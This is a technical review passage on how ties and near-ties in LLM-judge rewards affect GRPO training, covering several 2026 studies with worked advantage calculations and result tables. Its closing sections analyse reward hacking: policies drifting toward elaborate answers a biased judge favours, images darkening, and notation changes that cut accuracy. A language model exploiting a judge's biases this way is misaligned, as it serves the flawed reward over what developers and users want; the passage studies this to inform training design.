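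Subtracting the group average does no harm when win rates are the only reward. In a group without ties, the average win rate is always one half, so GRPO subtracts the same constant every time, which doesn't change what the policy learns. The subtraction matters when a developer adds a win rate to an ordinary reward, such as a rating. Each answer's rating is part of the group's average, so subtracting the average cancels some of the rating's effect but none of the win rate's. Relative to the rating, the win rate then counts for 8/7 (about 1.14) times its stated weight in a group of eight, and twice its stated weight in a group of two. This calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

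Because the average win rate stays constant during training, a developer also can't use it to tell whether the policy is improving, getting worse or exploiting the judge.

The analysis by Gao and colleagues implies that training on circular preferences may not settle on any answer. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a policy that mostly writes A would shift towards C, then B, then back to A. Gao and colleagues don't test this with a real judge.

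They test what happens when a developer tries to keep a variety of good answers. Suppose the reward for each of two answers rises with how different they are. Both answers get the same bonus, so subtracting the mean reward removes it. Two different good answers then get an advantage of zero, just as two copies of the same answer would.

In one experiment, a model answered survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and the reward was designed to make its answers match the country's real distribution. After GRPO training with two answers per question, the model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time on 97% of the test questions. Its error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected method, which also credits an answer for its effect on the rest of the group, lowered the error to 0.08. Larger groups only partly solved the problem, since GRPO's error was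 still 0.18 with eight answers per question. So although a tie between two good answers leaves the policy unchanged, it doesn't prevent the policy from losing variety over the rest of training.

### Ranking correct answers, with ties

Gondara and colleagues found no reliable difference between judging formats after fine-tuning models on the top-scoring answers. This result may not hold for reinforcement learning, where how the other answers rank also affects the policy.

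Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about images. A program checked each final answer, so all correct answers tied even if some had poor reasoning. To break these ties, they had a language-model judge sort the correct answers into ranked tiers. They told it to put equally good solutions in the same tier and not to force an order without a clear difference.

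Each correct answer gets one point for every correct answer in a lower tier and half a point for every other answer in its own tier. The developer then divides the total by the number of other correct answers. If A is best, B and C tie, and D is worst, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the average gives +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, which the developer adds to the reward of 1 for being correct. If all the answers tie, each one's reward stays at 1.

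The table shows average results on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. In the last column, a correct answer counts only if another judge finds that the reasoning supports it.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and supported |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Plus scores for each reasoning step | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Plus a separate rating of each answer | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Plus tiers with ties | 55.9% | 54.7% |

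Ranking answers in tiers did better than rating them separately, but no run required the judge to give a strict order, so the experiment doesn't show what allowing ties contributed. The two formats also differed in that only the ranking prompt included the reference answer, and only the ranking was limited to correct answers.

Tiers also gave more stable rewards than ratings. When Jia and colleagues repeated the judging four times on the same answers, the variance of the rewards was 0.016 with tiers and 0.026 with ratings. Part of that difference may be automatic, because the ranking always adds zero to the reward for a wrong answer.

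Allowing ties protects the policy from exaggerated differences in quality only when the whole group ties. Suppose all eight answers are correct, and the judge puts one in the top tier and the other seven together in the tier below. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the top answer gets an advantage of 2.65 even if it was only slightly better.

### Forcing a winner, then ignoring small differences

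In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach, forcing a choice first and discarding weak results afterwards. Their models fix bugs in real software, and a test suite decides whether each attempt passes. On hard tasks, all eight attempts may fail and so tie. The model being trained then compares pairs of its own failed attempts, picks the one in each pair that made more progress, and marks the preference as slight, clear or strong. It can see a reference solution while judging.

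A weighted Bradley-Terry model turns these comparisons into scores, which the researchers standardise. Any attempt within half a standard deviation of the average gets no extra reward. The best attempts gain at most 0.15 and the worst lose at most 0.15, so a failed attempt can never outscore a successful one. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 tasks.

| Extra reward | Average success rate | Solved in at least one of three tries |
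|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Random, within the same range | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| Comparisons, small differences kept | 32.0% | 45.6% |
| Comparisons, small differences removed | 32.6% | 44.0% |
| Same, with a smoother transition | 33.2% | 46.6% |

With the random rewards, where an arbitrary order decided the reward, the average success rate hardly changed, but the model solved fewer tasks at least once in three tries. Removing small differences raised the average by 0.6 points and lowered the share of tasks solved at least once by 1.6. Neither change means much, since the final method's success rate varied between evaluation runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

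The filter can't detect when every attempt in a group is equally bad, because the scores are standardised before it applies. If the judge forces four such attempts into a strict, evenly spaced order, the middle two get no reward, but the first and last still get +0.15 and −0.15.

These small rewards produce small advantages only because Wu and colleagues didn't use GRPO. Their method subtracts the average reward of the other attempts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. In the example with four failed attempts, the best one has an advantage of 0.20, compared with 1 for a single success among three failures. With GRPO these would be 1.41 and 1.73, so an arbitrary choice between failures would count nearly as much as solving the task.

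Wu and colleagues also had the judge score the whole group from 1 to 5, with ties allowed. This brought no clear improvement in preliminary runs and they didn't develop it further, so the result is little evidence against ties.

### Verdicts, probabilities and logarithms

A language-model judge's probabilities can also separate answers that would get the same verdict. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a strong model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, estimates the probability that it wrote a given answer, and a small Qwen model learns to raise that probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability, which worked better than several other conversions the researchers tried.

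This invented example shows why the choice can matter. The judge gives four answers probabilities of 1%, 2%, 40% and 80%.

| Reward | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1 if the probability is at least 50%, otherwise 0 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| The probability | −0.92, −0.88, +0.28, +1.52 |
| The logarithm of the probability | −1.17, −0.80, +0.80, +1.17 |

The yes-or-no verdict gives the 40% answer the same reward as the 1% answer. Using the probability as the reward separates those two but hardly distinguishes 1% from 2%, while using its logarithm separates all four answers. If no answer reached 50%, every verdict would be "no", and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

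The main experiments compared the logarithm with a program that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy wrote a group of four answers to each question. The program gave all four the same reward in 74% to 93% of groups, depending on the type of task, whereas the logarithm did so in at most 1.1%. Yet the models trained with the two rewards had similar accuracy, averaged over three runs.

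| Task | Before training | Judge's log probability | Correct or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 57.9% | 70.3% | 69.0% |
| Mathematics | 55.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Programming | 38.8% | 44.3% | 47.0% |
| Database queries | 47.9% | 59.8% | 59.0% |

The correctness reward got no training signal from most of its groups but still did better on two of the four tasks. The judge's reward used nearly every group but was often wrong. In one run, it ranked correct answers above wrong ones in 71% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. Some of its finer distinctions were still useful. When all four programs in a group failed, it gave the higher reward to the one that passed more of the individual tests in 62% of pairs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ties, because the two rewards also measure different things: the judge's measures authorship and the other measures correctness.

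### How a policy can exploit near-ties

Suppose a policy writes two equally good answers, one elaborate and one plain, and a judge forced to choose picks the elaborate one 70% of the time. GRPO gives the winner an advantage of +1 and the loser −1, so the elaborate answer's average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The policy's answers become more elaborate even though the elaborate ones were no better. If the judge could declare a tie and did so on 90% of such pairs, with the same bias on the rest, the average would fall to +0.04 and the answers would become elaborate much more slowly.

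Some developers filter out tied groups because the policy learns nothing from them. If developers then add new groups until the batch is full, they lose the protection that ties provided. Training then uses only pairs in which the judge preferred one response, and the average advantage returns to +0.4.

The drift can continue even as it lowers quality. If the judge's bias toward elaborate answers adds 0.5 to their score on the Bradley-Terry scale, training favors elaboration that lowers quality by up to 0.5. The drift stops when the answers in a group no longer differ in style or when the loss of quality outweighs the bias. It doesn't require the policy to have any information about the judge, because training reinforces whichever answers win.

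This account is partly measured and partly inferred. Tripathi and colleagues showed that a change of tone can reverse a judge's comparisons, and Chen and colleagues found that training without ties can leave large reward gaps between tied outputs. *Pref-GRPO* describes a policy that exploited its reward model, with scores rising as the images became darker. The role of near-ties in causing the darkening is inferred from the tightly clustered scores and the milder drift when win rates replaced them. The reward model might have favoured dark images even when the gaps were large.

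*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* contains a less certain case. In one run, GPT-5 Mini replaced DeepSeek as the judge of authorship and gave ten verdicts on each answer. Before training, it already classified 85% of the small model's answers to mathematics questions as its own, which left little room to tell those answers apart. Training raised this to 88%, while measured accuracy fell from 55.7% to 33.1%. The small model had started to write its final answers in a mathematical notation that the grading program didn't accept. The judge's reward didn't prevent this change, but the study doesn't show that the new notation caused the higher reward. This was also a single run, and accuracy rose on the other three tasks with the same judge.

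Exact ties have their own risk, because the policy can drift in any direction the reward doesn't measure. When Jia and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers, the share of answers with inconsistent reasoning rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, two of the three models trained only for correctness on the common-sense questions ended up giving four-token answers. Their accuracy hardly fell, but a developer who wanted explanations would no longer have got them.

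A more direct test would use a harmless feature that a judge is known to favour slightly, such as a closing summary. The developer would train copies of one policy with the same judge, changing only whether small gaps count as wins or ties and whether GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If near-ties cause the exploitation, closing summaries should become more common fastest when small gaps count as wins and GRPO divides by the standard deviation.
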